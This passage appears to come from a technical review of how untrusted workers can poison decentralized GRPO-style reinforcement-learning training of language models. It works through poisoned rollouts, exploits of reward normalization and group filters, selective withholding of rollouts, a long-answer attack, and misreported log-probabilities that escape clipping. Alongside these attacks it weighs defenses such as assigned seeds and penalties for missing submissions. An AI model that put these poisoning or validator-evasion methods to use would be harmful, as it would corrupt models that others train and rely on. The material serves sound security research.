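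As honest workers improve, the ideal share of poisoned rollouts rises from half the group at q = 0 to about 63% at q = 0.6, and approaches two thirds as q nears 1. Blagoev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a rougher model, in which honest rewards follow a bell curve. They describe the attack as still strong when honest rollouts earn an average of 0.4. With rewards of 0 and 1, an attacker with a quarter of the group then has a push of 0.23, about half its initial value. This weaker push is consistent with the slower spread of most attacks in their 3-billion-parameter models.

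### What happened when the attacker's share fell

Blagoev and colleagues varied the attacker's share in two of their attacks. With horizontal sharing, the inserted phrase stopped spreading when the share was very low, but with vertical sharing, the false equation lost little of its success as the share fell.

The push does not predict this. A vertical attacker with a share f of all rollouts controls a share f of the groups and can reach a push of 0.5 in each, for an average of f/2 over the batch. Cutting f from a quarter to a twelfth lowers it from 0.125 to 0.042. The same cut lowers the horizontal push from 0.43 to 0.28 if honest rollouts all fail, and from 0.16 to 0.06 if 60% of them succeed. By this measure, the horizontal attack is stronger whenever less than 80% of the group succeeds, and early in training it should also keep more of its strength at low shares.

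The attack's effect also depends on what else the update reinforces. In a horizontal group, GRPO reinforces the honest correct answers too, and by Bay and Yearick's result the policy moves toward the average of all correct rollouts. If honest workers succeed 60% of the time, poisoned rollouts make up 36% of the correct ones when the attacker supplies a quarter of the group, but only 13% when it supplies a twelfth. In a vertical attacker's group, poisoned rollouts can make up all of the correct ones at any level of participation. A lower level of participation reduces the number of such groups, but not the proportion of poisoned rollouts within each. The experiments also used the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, so the make-up of an update probably matters more than its raw size.

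Honest answers counteract poisoned ones most directly when they contain a different token at the same point. For example, a correct solution with 2 + 2 = 4 counteracts a poisoned one with 2 + 2 = 5. But the vertical attacker chose questions that honest workers rarely answered in the same batch.

An inserted phrase meets less resistance because honest rollouts omit it whether they are right or wrong, and their advantages do not add up to a push against it. Timing may better explain why the phrase fails. When the attacker submits only a small share of the rollouts, the phrase spreads slowly, and the push toward it shrinks as the honest models learn to solve the problems.

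Blagoev and colleagues attribute the advantage of vertical sharing to the attacker's control over every rollout for a prompt, but they did not isolate that cause, because their comparison changed the content of the attack along with the sharing scheme. When they repeated the phrase and code attacks with the schemes swapped, at the usual 25% share, the results were similar. The advantage may therefore matter mainly to attackers who have a small share or need to choose their questions.

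### Other ways to normalize rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes much of their weight. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits this division and uses the reward minus the mean as the advantage. In a group with no other successes, each poisoned rollout then has an advantage of 1 − p, and the push becomes p(1 − p). One poisoned rollout in 12 gets 31% of the maximum push, compared with 55% when the division is included.

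*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that not dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards shrinks a lone success's advantage nearly threefold in a group of eight, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. However, a higher learning rate can offset a uniform reduction, so it is more useful to compare different groups under the same method.

Three other methods give very different results for an attacker. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO weights each question by √(p(1 − p)) and Dr. GRPO by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. It also tests a version without this weight, so every question with both right and wrong answers counts equally. Wang and colleagues' *SignBalance* gives every correct rollout the same fixed advantage and scales the advantages of the wrong ones to balance the total. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric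 Verifier Costs* (2026) includes a version of GRPO that divides by the group's mean reward.

The table below applies each formula to an attack. The first column of numbers compares the push from one and from six poisoned successes among 12 rollouts, when all the others fail. The second shows how much of its push an attacker with a 25% share keeps if honest workers succeed 90% of the time instead of always failing. These figures are calculations, and none of the sources tested the methods against an attacker.

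| Method | One poisoned success compared with six | Push kept when honest workers succeed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| SignBalance | 17% | 100% |
| Dr. GRPO | 31% | 10% |
| GRPO | 55% | 16% |
| Equal weight for every question | 100% | 27% |
| Division by the mean | 183% | 3% |

No method in the table is best in both columns. SignBalance removes the extra weight on lone successes, so an attacker gains little from adding filler, but it also removes the protection a network gets from competent honest workers. Dividing by the mean does the opposite. A single poisoned success among 11 failures pushes the policy harder than six among six failures, while an attacker in a group of competent honest workers has almost no effect. Dr. GRPO is better than standard GRPO in both columns.

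Dropping the division seems to do little harm to honest training, at least on a small scale. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* tested four variants on GSM8K with a model of about a billion parameters, running each twice for 80 steps. Their average accuracies ranged from 0.497 to 0.537. Dr. GRPO's two runs reached 0.529 and 0.544, compared with 0.526 for one run of the standard method.

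The argument for dividing by the group's standard deviation is that it helps the policy learn from rare successes on hard problems. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, with 6,000 artificial prompts and no language model, the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts reached 0.99 with GRPO, which keeps the division, and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, which removes it. However, the division gives the same boost to a lone poisoned answer.

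GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a phrase in a 50-token solution gets four times as much weight per token as the same phrase in a 200-token solution with the same advantage. Dr. GRPO drops this division too. Templar Research weights every token equally in grail's token-level loss, because dividing by length weakened the signal from long reasoning. Equal weighting removes the extra weight on short poisoned answers, but it gives longer rollouts more total influence.

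### Groups with identical rewards

All these methods need at least one success and one failure. Removing the division does not rescue a group whose rewards are all the same, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) notes. Among honest rollouts that succeed at rate q, a group of G has identical rewards with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G

Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update, and drawing groups directly from the recorded answers gave 43%. Even with 64 rollouts per group, 17% of groups would produce no update.

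An attacker can create a learning signal in such a group. On a prompt that honest workers solve 5% of the time, nine honest rollouts all fail in 63% of groups, and without the attacker the policy would learn nothing from those groups. If three poisoned rollouts succeed, the honest failures act as filler and the push is 0.43. A horizontal attacker who has the answers therefore gains most on the hardest prompts.

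At the other extreme, when all nine honest rollouts succeed, three more correct answers from the attacker would leave the rewards identical. If the attacker makes one of its three rollouts fail, the other two each get an advantage of 0.30 and produce a combined push of 0.05. Deliberately failing a rollout helps the attacker only when honest workers almost always succeed. Averaged over all groups, it raises the push from 0.056 to 0.071 at a success rate of 90%, but lowers it from 0.165 to 0.134 at 60%.

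### When a small bonus decides the update

Many reward functions add a small term for length or format. Write the reward of a correct rollout as 1 + λb, where b is the bonus score and λ its weight. If every rollout in the group is correct, GRPO's advantage is

(λb − mean of λb) / (standard deviation of λb) = (b − mean of b) / (standard deviation of b)

Because the weight λ cancels, setting it low does not reduce the bonus's influence in these groups. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which adds a quality score to rewards for robot tasks, identifies this problem and leaves out the division to preserve the chosen weight.

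INTELLECT-2's length penalty shows the scale of the effect. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group are correct, 15 miss the target length by 10 tokens, and one hits it exactly. With a penalty of 0.0003 per token, the 15 each get a reward of 0.997 and the other gets 1. Standard GRPO then gives the exact-length rollout an advantage of 3.87, the same as a single correct rollout would get among 15 failures. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation in the denominator, but that helps only if the constant is comparable to the spread in rewards.

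A vertical attacker can use such a bonus instead of the filler, submitting only correct answers and making the poisoned ones score slightly better on length or format. The group's success rate would then not look unusual.

A larger bonus can even give honest, correct answers a negative advantage. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers, where a length penalty reduces the correct answers' rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The third correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so the update makes it less likely. If the two shorter answers were poisoned, the attacker would suppress an honest answer as well as promote their own.

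The evidence that small reward differences can disrupt training comes from runs that nobody tried to manipulate. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in groups of 16, with a bonus for short correct answers. After they added a length term with a weight of only 0.01 to the reward for wrong answers, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. Larger weights gave similar results.

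Lee and colleagues blame the collapse on groups with nearly identical rewards, where they argue that the advantage can grow without limit. This overstates the effect, since an advantage in a group of 16 cannot exceed 3.87. Their printed formula also penalizes short wrong answers, but they explain the collapse as if it penalized long ones. One of the two runs with no length term on wrong answers collapsed too. The experiments show that training with length bonuses can be fragile, but they do not establish how much of this comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation.

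*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) explains more clearly how dividing by a group's standard deviation changes its relative weight. With rewards of 0 and 1 in groups of eight, the standard deviation of any group with varied rewards is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes relative weights by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards aren't confined to such a narrow range. In the paper's setting, where models recommend items and 40 people's choices set the reward, a single person's vote can produce the same advantage as a unanimous choice, a 40-fold amplification that the paper calls a worst case. One training run with these rewards diverged, but another with a length control worked normally.

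The simplest remedy is again to drop the division by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both quality and diversity when rewards were continuous and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noiseless. A network could also use one standard deviation for the whole batch, so that an attacker who controls a single group can't make the denominator tiny.

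### Filters that prefer mixed groups

Groups with identical rewards waste computing power, so many trainers filter them out. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more. An attacker's engineered groups always pass this filter. If the attacker supplies 25% of the groups and 44% of the honest groups have identical rewards, the share Bay and Yearick estimated for Big-Math, then the attacker supplies 37% of the groups left after filtering. A continuous bonus makes the filter ineffective because exact ties almost never occur, so even a group of 12 correct, poisoned answers has some variation in reward.

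In grail, Templar Research had three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer could use, so it discarded groups with identical rewards, scored the rest on reward per token and on the variance of advantages within the group, and kept the top fraction. A group of short rollouts, half of them correct, would probably score well on both. In the worst case, an attacker who submitted 10% of the groups could get all of them selected and supply 30% to 40% of the training data.

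The published description of grail doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this would happen there. With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO gives the advantages in every mixed group a variance of 1, so the ranking can distinguish such groups only if it measures variance before the division. Engineered groups would also have to pass grail's checks on how the text was generated, but the trainer is already using the rollouts while validators run these checks.

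*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes a method that generates a few rollouts for each prompt, ranks the prompts by the variance of their rewards, and generates more rollouts for the top fraction. If untrusted workers supplied the first few rollouts, they could raise the reward variance of the prompts they chose and so direct more compute to them.

A trainer can apply the same preference within a group. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) keeps the subset of rollouts with the highest reward variance, which always consists of some of the highest-scoring and some of the lowest-scoring ones. With rewards of 0 and 1, that subset is half successes and half failures whenever there are enough of each, as *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes. In a group of 12 with three poisoned successes, seven honest successes and two failures, the push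 is 0.11. If the trainer keeps both failures and two successes chosen at random, the average push rises to 0.15, because the filter has removed most of the honest successes that were diluting the attack.

*EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) goes further on hard prompts. If the first few rollouts all fail, it generates about 20 more, discards the failures, and stores the successes for repeated use in training. This helps a centralized system learn more from a rare success, but in an open network, a poisoned rollout that was the only success among 20 would have an advantage of 4.36 and could influence several updates after a single submission.

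## Withholding rollouts and choosing which to submit

A worker can steer the policy by choosing which of its genuine rollouts to submit. Every token, reward and log-probability it reports is accurate, but the trainer learns from a distorted sample of the policy's behavior.

### How selection acts as a reward

Suppose the worker submits a rollout y with probability k(y), which can depend on anything in the text, including whether the answer is right. Averaged over everything the worker generates, the update becomes

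update = average, over rollouts y drawn from π, of k(y) · (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where b is the baseline, which GRPO sets to the group's mean reward. Training therefore proceeds as if each rollout's advantage were k(r − b) instead of r − b. If k is the same for every rollout, it only shrinks the update. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* makes this point about trainers, noting that discarding rollouts at random leaves the expected update unchanged for a given number of rollouts. If k varies with the content, it adds the worker's own preference to the reward.

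A trainer who knew k could undo some of this by giving more weight to the kinds of rollouts that the worker often withholds. But the worker has no reason to reveal k, and no weighting can restore a kind of rollout that it never submits. Importance ratios do not help either, because they compare two policies' probabilities for a submitted text and carry no information about the texts the worker withheld.

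For example, say the policy answers in two styles, A and B, equally often, and each is right 60% of the time. Out of 100 rollouts, each style has 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With a fixed baseline of 0.6, a right answer has an advantage of 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, so both styles average zero if the worker submits everything. If the worker withholds the 20 wrong answers in style B, style A still averages

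0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

but style B loses its negative part and averages 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.24 per generated rollout.

Recomputing the baseline from the submitted rollouts widens the gap from 0.24 to 0.30. Of the 80 submitted rollouts, 60 are right, so the mean reward is 0.75. A right answer now has an advantage of 0.25 and a wrong one has −0.75. Style B averages 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.15, while style A averages 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. The update now pushes the policy away from style A, even though the worker submitted all of its style A answers. In honest training, a gap of 0.30 would mean that style B was right 30 percentage points more often than style A.

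The worker can also withhold right answers in style A. The table shows the same arithmetic for each choice, assuming the group is large and the worker supplies all of it.

| What the worker withholds | Share submitted | Success rate of submissions | Gap with baseline fixed at 0.6 | Gap with recomputed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers in style B | 80% | 75% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
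| Right answers in style A | 70% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Both | 50% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The last choice has the largest effect. It also leaves the success rate at an ordinary 60%, so a validator that tracked only each worker's success rate would not detect it. These gaps are averages per generated rollout. A worker with a quota would generate replacements for the rollouts it withheld, which would double the last gap to 0.96 per submitted rollout.

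### What happens when selection repeats

Some image services show users several outputs and train the next model on the ones they pick. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyzes the long-run effect mathematically, modeling each pick as a random choice that favors outputs with a higher reward. Repeated retraining on the picks moves the model toward the outputs users like best, even though nobody computes a reward.

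Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added malicious users to this model. Suppose a share φ of the users choose by a different reward, s, and that each user picks from a very large number of outputs. One round of retraining then multiplies the model's probability of output x by

(1 − φ) · exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r) + φ · exp(s(x)) / average of exp(s)

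The malicious picks still improve the model on average by the honest users' standard if the covariance of exp(r) and exp(s) is positive. If it is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed.

Even when the covariance is positive, a minority of selectors can spread a trait that honest users ignore. If 10% of outputs have such a trait and a quarter of the selectors always pick an output that has it, then by the formula the trait's share rises to 32.5% after one round, 49% after two and 95% after ten. These figures assume that the new model fully matches the selected data in each round. A reinforcement-learning update moves the policy much less, but in the same direction.

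Wei and Zhang also considered mixing in real data and concluded that this alone is not a sufficient defense. In the example, if half of the training data came from the original distribution, where the trait's share is 10%, the trait would settle at 28% instead of taking over. Adding trusted rollouts from the current policy would only slow the trait's spread, because they would contain it as often as the policy now produces it.

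### The long-answer attack

Blagoev and colleagues tested one attack that used selection alone to make the model expensive to run. For each question, the malicious worker sampled 80 answers from the policy and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. The honest models' answers more than doubled in length over the 100 iterations of training. Longer answers would also slow down training, because the workers have to generate them.

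The attack worked much better on the 3-billion-parameter models than on the 1.5-billion-parameter ones, perhaps because larger models can write longer chains of reasoning. It was also much stronger when workers shared groups horizontally. Withholding the answer key did not prevent the attack.

An attacker who selects among rollouts is limited to answer lengths the policy already produces, but that limit can rise during training. If answer lengths follow a bell curve, the longest of 80 is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Training on such answers raises the policy's typical length, and with it the length of the longest answer in the attacker's next 80 samples. The growth had limits in these experiments, as raising the maximum length of prompt and answer together from 1,024 tokens to 1,280 or 1,536 did not make the answers much longer.

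The attack also overcame GRPO's bias toward brevity. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that GRPO's division by length favors short correct answers over long ones. Weighting all tokens equally, as grail does, would remove this bias and probably make the attack stronger.

The attacker needs more computing power than an honest worker. In the vertical setup, an honest worker generates 96 rollouts for its eight questions, while sampling 80 answers to each question takes 640, nearly seven times as many. The number would be higher still if the attacker drew a new set of 80 for each of the 12 places in a group. The attacker would have needed some variation in reward within the group to create an advantage, but Blagoev and colleagues do not specify how it filled the other places.

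Neither of their defenses stopped the attack. The check on token ranks accepts these answers because the attacker sampled them from the policy under the same rules as everyone else. The judge model checks for mistakes and irrelevant material, and a long correct solution may contain neither. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a maximum length suited to the task. A length target in the reward, like INTELLECT-2's, should also help, since an overlong answer would no longer earn the highest reward. Both remedies depend on knowing that length is the trait to control, and a worker could instead select for a tone, an opinion or a preferred programming library.

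### Why selected samples look normal

There is a limit to how far selection can shift the distribution of answers. If a worker ranks n samples by any score and submits the best, no answer can be more than n times as likely among its submissions as it is under the policy. The average shift, measured by the KL divergence of the submitted distribution from the policy, is at most

ln n − (n − 1) / n

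For n = 80, this is 4.38 − 0.99, or about 3.4 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so 3.4 nats is a factor of about 30.) Over a 300-token answer, that averages only 0.011 nats per token. Five inserted tokens that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the policy together account for 46 nats. A check on individual tokens can therefore easily catch an inserted phrase but has almost nothing to detect in a selected sample.

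The same limit applies to the attacker. With 80 attempts, a worker has about a 55% chance of finding a behavior that occurs in 1% of rollouts, and about an 8% chance of finding one that occurs in 0.1%. It would almost never find the Radiohead title from the phrase attack. Selection can make an existing behavior more common, and each increase makes that behavior easier to find again, but it is a poor way to teach the policy an arbitrary string.

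A worker's submissions are easier to judge together than one at a time. The average length of 96 independent honest rollouts varies by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Submitting the longest of every 80 rollouts shifts the average by about 2.4 standard deviations, and even submitting the longer of every two shifts it by 0.56. A validator could spot both within one iteration by comparing lengths on the same prompts. It would need other rollouts for those prompts, which horizontal sharing supplies automatically and vertical sharing does not. More importantly, it would have to measure the right trait. Testing for hundreds of traits would cause more false alarms and could still miss the one the attacker chose.

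### Withholding every wrong answer

A worker could also use the cruder strategy of withholding all its failures. In a vertical group, this would have no effect under GRPO, because when every reward is 1, every advantage is zero. With a fixed baseline, or in a group where other workers supply the failures, the trainer would still learn from the successes.

In theory, this selection is fairly harmless. If k depends only on whether the answer is right and b is between 0 and 1, then k(r − b) has one value for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers. On a single prompt, this is the same reward on a different scale, so the expected update keeps its direction.

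Training on successes alone is also an established method. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes it as reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning and notes that it is stable because its objective has an upper bound. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that training on successes raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof writes the expected reward as an average over existing data, weighting each correct answer by u, the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the distribution that produced the data. It then obtains the bound by replacing u with 1 + log u, which is never larger than u. The two are equal only at u = 1, so the bound loosens as the policy moves away from that distribution.

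Practice differs from theory because the trainer has only a few samples per prompt. Suppose a problem has two good solutions but only one appears in the batch. Reinforcing it takes probability from everything else, including the other good solution. Penalizing a wrong answer moves probability from that answer to all the alternatives.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared training on right answers only, on wrong answers only, and on both. With right answers only, the policy quickly became less varied and its answers got shorter. The damage depended on the model:

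- Qwen2.5-7B-Math still improved, but less than when it trained on both kinds of answer.
- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got worse at reasoning.
- Qwen3-8B-Base's reward fell sharply and later recovered, but by then the model had learned to guess answers without working through the problem.

*EAPO* (2026) reports the same loss of variety and length for Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions.

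Partial withholding should have a milder version of this effect. With a fixed baseline, withholding a random half of the failures has the same average effect as halving their negative advantages. Tang and colleagues scaled positive and negative advantages separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Math and found that their ratio mattered more than their absolute size. Validation results were best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. A worker that withholds failures shifts the ratio the other way, giving right answers more relative weight.

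### Selection by the trainer

Trainers also discard rollouts deliberately, which can speed up training. Rollouts can be generated efficiently in parallel, but updating the policy takes a lot of memory. In one measurement in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, generating 512 rollouts at once on each processor instead of eight cut the time per token by a factor of 21, but the update ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts. The paper's method, PODS, keeps the rollouts with the most varied rewards. In six setups with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, it reached standard GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster.

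One of these setups trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school-level word problems, usually keeping 16 of 64 rollouts. Performance dropped little until the trainer kept as few as four. Keeping the rollouts with the most varied rewards worked better than keeping a random selection or keeping only those with the highest rewards, which removes most of the negative feedback. The paper cautions that PODS makes the training data differ from the policy's own distribution, so it may not suit methods that require an exact match.

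These results are consistent with the calculation above. PODS selects rollouts by reward, which does not favor one style over another if rewards are right-or-wrong and PODS breaks ties at random. The trainer also sees the whole set before applying a rule it chose. A worker that filters its rollouts before submission can use a secret rule based on their content, and the trainer never sees the rollouts that the worker withheld.

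Such filtering is common enough that a network cannot treat selection as a sign of an attack. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a second method, CPPO, which drops rollouts with small advantages and uses the saved computing power for more prompts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 works on making rollouts more efficient and warns that changing how a system generates rollouts can change what the policy learns from them.

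### Selection that nobody intended

Timing can also select rollouts. Many systems now generate and train at the same time, so the trainer uses whichever rollouts are ready. Suppose half of the answers take one minute and half take four. If a system starts 100 rollouts together and trains on the first 50 to finish, it may learn only from the short ones. The mix corrects itself after the system has run for a while, because long answers then finish at the same rate as they start.

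DeepSeek encountered this problem while training a 552-billion-parameter model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), short samples dominated the first batches, and the policy risked overfitting to them. The engineers added an option to discard short samples that return early. They also limited how many rollouts from each dataset could run at once, to keep quick tasks from crowding out slow ones. The report does not measure how much harm the bias would have done without these steps.

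A filter that rejects stale rollouts can introduce a different bias. A rollout becomes stale when the trainer updates the policy after the worker has started generating it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling et al., 2026) distinguishes updates that happen while the rollout is being generated from those that happen while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Hard problems often need long answers, which span more updates, so a filter that rejects the stalest rollouts may reject answers to the hardest problems.

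The evidence for this is suggestive. In a test with a fixed policy, groups of rollouts with lower accuracy tended to be staler. In a training run that filtered by age, the reward late in training was higher than in ordinary synchronous training, which may mean the remaining problems were easier.

Li and colleagues' method, PACE, still counts the waiting time in full, but it reduces the penalty for updates during generation if the newer policy gives the text already written about the same probability as before. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

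| Training method | Qwen3-8B, single answers | Qwen3-4B, with code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, filtered by age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Filtering by age still worked far better than not filtering, so in these runs stale data did more harm than any bias toward easy problems. PACE added two more points, perhaps because the age filter had been removing useful hard problems, but the comparison does not show that this caused the gain.

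Open networks have the same pressures, and their machines are slower and less reliable. In INTELLECT-2, the relay servers kept only the last five versions of the weights, and the system usually rejected rollouts generated with outdated weights. A slow computer would therefore be more likely to lose its long answers than its short ones. This makes deliberate withholding harder to prove, because a worker that drops certain rollouts can look like one with a poor connection.

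### Assigned prompts and repeated attempts

Choosing prompts is selection as well. It determines which problems shape the policy, and the false-equation attack depended on it. INTELLECT-2 prevents workers from choosing freely by deriving each draw from a seed, a number that fixes the output of a random-number generator:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this rule to stop workers from picking easy problems or ones they had already completed. A validator can repeat the draw from the seed and confirm that the worker answered the right prompts. The submission count also makes it harder to skip a prompt, because if the worker submits nothing, the count stays the same and the next draw in that step gives the same prompts.

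The worker can still sit out the rest of the step and return for the next one. Since the formula contains nothing secret, the worker can also calculate in advance which prompts a given address will receive at a given step. If outsiders can register many addresses, they could use only those with suitable prompts. Adding to the formula a random number published after registration and shortly before each step would make this planning much harder.

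The seed does not control the response, and none of INTELLECT-2's listed checks fixes the random numbers the worker uses to write it or limits how many responses the worker may write. A worker could answer an assigned prompt 80 times and submit its favorite, and this rollout should pass every check as easily as an honest one. The check on how a response ends looks for responses that stop too early, since a worker saves computing power by cutting them short, but not for unusually long ones.

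The main deterrent is therefore the compute needed to generate extra rollouts. Eighty attempts at a long reasoning problem with a 32-billion-parameter model would take a lot of compute, but a milder attack needs far fewer attempts. Choosing between two samples takes twice as much compute as honest work, and the strongest selection in the two-style example also requires generating only two rollouts for each one submitted.

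### Public seeds for the answers

To stop repeated attempts, a network can also fix the randomness used to generate the response. Software chooses each token by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then drawing a random number. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the number 0.62 selects the second. If the random numbers come from a known seed, the prompt and the policy's weights determine the entire response. Another machine can then regenerate the response and reject any submission that differs.

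Blagoev and colleagues suggested this defense but did not build it. They argue that it could be perfect if every machine performs exactly the same calculations. It would stop the long-answer attack only if the network assigned the seed. A worker that picked its own seed and published it afterward could try 80 seeds and reveal the one that gave the longest answer, and the validator would reproduce that answer exactly.

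Exact reproduction is difficult across different hardware because processors round numbers differently, and a tiny change in a probability can move the boundary between two tokens past the random number used to choose between them. If this changes one token in 10,000, about 63% of 10,000-token responses will contain a difference, and the text after the first changed token will usually be different too. As a solution, Blagoev and colleagues point to software that performs every operation in a fixed order, so that results match to the last bit. INTELLECT-2 instead used a proof that tolerates small numerical differences, so that people could contribute with many kinds of processors.

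A compromise would be to check each token against the text the worker submitted before it, and to accept a mismatch when the random number lies close to a boundary. This would avoid diverging texts but leave the worker some choice. If either of two tokens would pass at one position in 1,000, a response of 10,000 tokens has about ten such positions, which allows around 1,000 versions. The tolerance would have to be very small to prevent selection in long responses.

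In asynchronous training, if the network accepts answers from any of several recent versions of the policy, a worker can get one possible answer from each version for the same seed. The network would therefore have to specify the version along with the seed. DeepSeek's system also lets the policy change mid-rollout, so a validator would need to know which version generated each token. The method is unsuited to SAPO, where workers train different models, and to tasks in which a tool can return different results at different times.

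### Penalties for missing submissions

A worker can read an answer and decline to submit it even if the answer is perfectly reproducible. In the two-style example, the worker only has to withhold some of the answers it was assigned, and never needs to attempt a prompt twice.

INTELLECT-2 seems not to have prevented workers from withholding rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues describe penalties for invalid submissions but none for missing ones. Workers could join and leave at any time, and the trainer filled a shortfall by requesting more rollouts, so another rollout would have replaced a withheld one.

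To penalize missing answers, a network would have to assign each answer to a particular worker with a deadline, and tolerate some honest failures. A worker could stay within that tolerance and still have some influence. If the network allows 5% of assigned answers to go missing, the worker in the example can withhold a quarter of its wrong answers in style B, which creates a gap of about 0.06 between the styles instead of 0.30. Tolerating fewer failures would shrink the gap further but exclude more people with unreliable connections. The penalty may not deter someone who can easily rejoin under a new address.

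Counting a missing answer as a failure only partly repairs the update. In the example, it would bring the mean reward back from 0.75 to 0.60 and reduce the gap from 0.30 to 0.24. The rest would remain because the trainer cannot make an answer less likely without its text. Discarding every incomplete group would remove this imbalance within groups, but the worker could still choose which groups the trainer keeps. In horizontal sharing, the worker could also get other workers' rollouts discarded by withholding one of its own.

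Assigned seeds allow a better repair because the network can give the same prompt, seed and policy version to another worker, who should produce the answer the first one withheld. Withholding then delays the answer without removing it. If a quarter of the workers are dishonest and cooperate, a randomly chosen replacement will withhold the answer again about a quarter of the time, so the network may have to try more than once. Each attempt makes the rollout staler, and long answers have the least time left before the deadline. If the deadline passes before an honest worker finishes, the trainer must wait or go ahead without that answer.

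## False log-probabilities in asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, workers generate rollouts with an older policy than the one the trainer is updating. Suppose the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the current policy gives it 0.2. The token then appears in 30% of the rollouts, although the current policy would choose it only 20% of the time. Multiplying the token's gradient by the importance ratio, 0.2 / 0.3, corrects for this difference. The trainer cannot observe the denominator, which is the probability with which the worker's machine chose the token. A worker that misstates this probability can change how much each token in its rollouts counts.

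### Three policies and two ratios

The open-source library verl, which trains language models by reinforcement learning, distinguishes three policies, as Li (2025) explains in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*. The behavior policy is the distribution that produced the rollout. The proximal policy is the trainer's own policy when it starts on a batch, and it stays fixed until the batch is finished. The current policy changes with every optimizer step. The importance ratio is then a product of two parts:

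current / behavior = (proximal / behavior) × (current / proximal)

The first part, the correction ratio, accounts for outdated weights and for numerical differences between the worker's software and the trainer's. The second, the update ratio, measures how far the policy has moved since the trainer started on the batch.

GRPO limits the update ratio by clipping, which it inherits from an older method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For a token with advantage A, the trainer maximizes the smaller of

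ratio × A and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

where ε is typically 0.2, so the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. When the first expression is smaller, the token's gradient is the usual one multiplied by the ratio. When the second is smaller because the ratio has left that range, the expression is a constant and the token has no gradient. This happens to a token with a positive advantage once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and to one with a negative advantage once the ratio drops below 0.8.

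The library offers two ways to get the old log-probabilities. In decoupled mode, the trainer computes them by running the text through its own policy before the update. In bypass mode, it uses the log-probabilities that came with the rollout for both the behavior and the proximal policy, which saves a pass through the model.

In decoupled mode, the worker's reported log-probabilities still matter if the trainer also applies the correction ratio, because they appear in its denominator. INTELLECT-2 avoided this by omitting the ratio. Jaghouar and colleagues computed the old log-probabilities with the policy at the start of each optimization step, not the older policy that had generated the rollouts, so nothing corrected for the delay of two or more steps. A trainer could correct for the delay without relying on workers' reports by recomputing the log-probabilities with the older weights, which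 it published itself.

### Four ways to misreport a token

In bypass mode, if the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.2, an honest worker using the same policy would report 0.2, and the ratio would be 1.

Suppose the worker reports 0.02 instead, so the ratio is 10. If the advantage is +1, the two expressions are 10 and 1.2. The smaller is the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, the expressions are −10 and −1.2. The smaller is −10, so the gradient lowering the token's probability is ten times as large as it should be.

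Reporting a probability of 0.5 makes the ratio 0.4. With an advantage of +1, the unclipped and clipped terms are 0.4 and 0.8, and the token gets 40% of its proper weight. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −0.4 and −0.8. The smaller is now −0.8, a constant with no gradient, so the token is not penalized.

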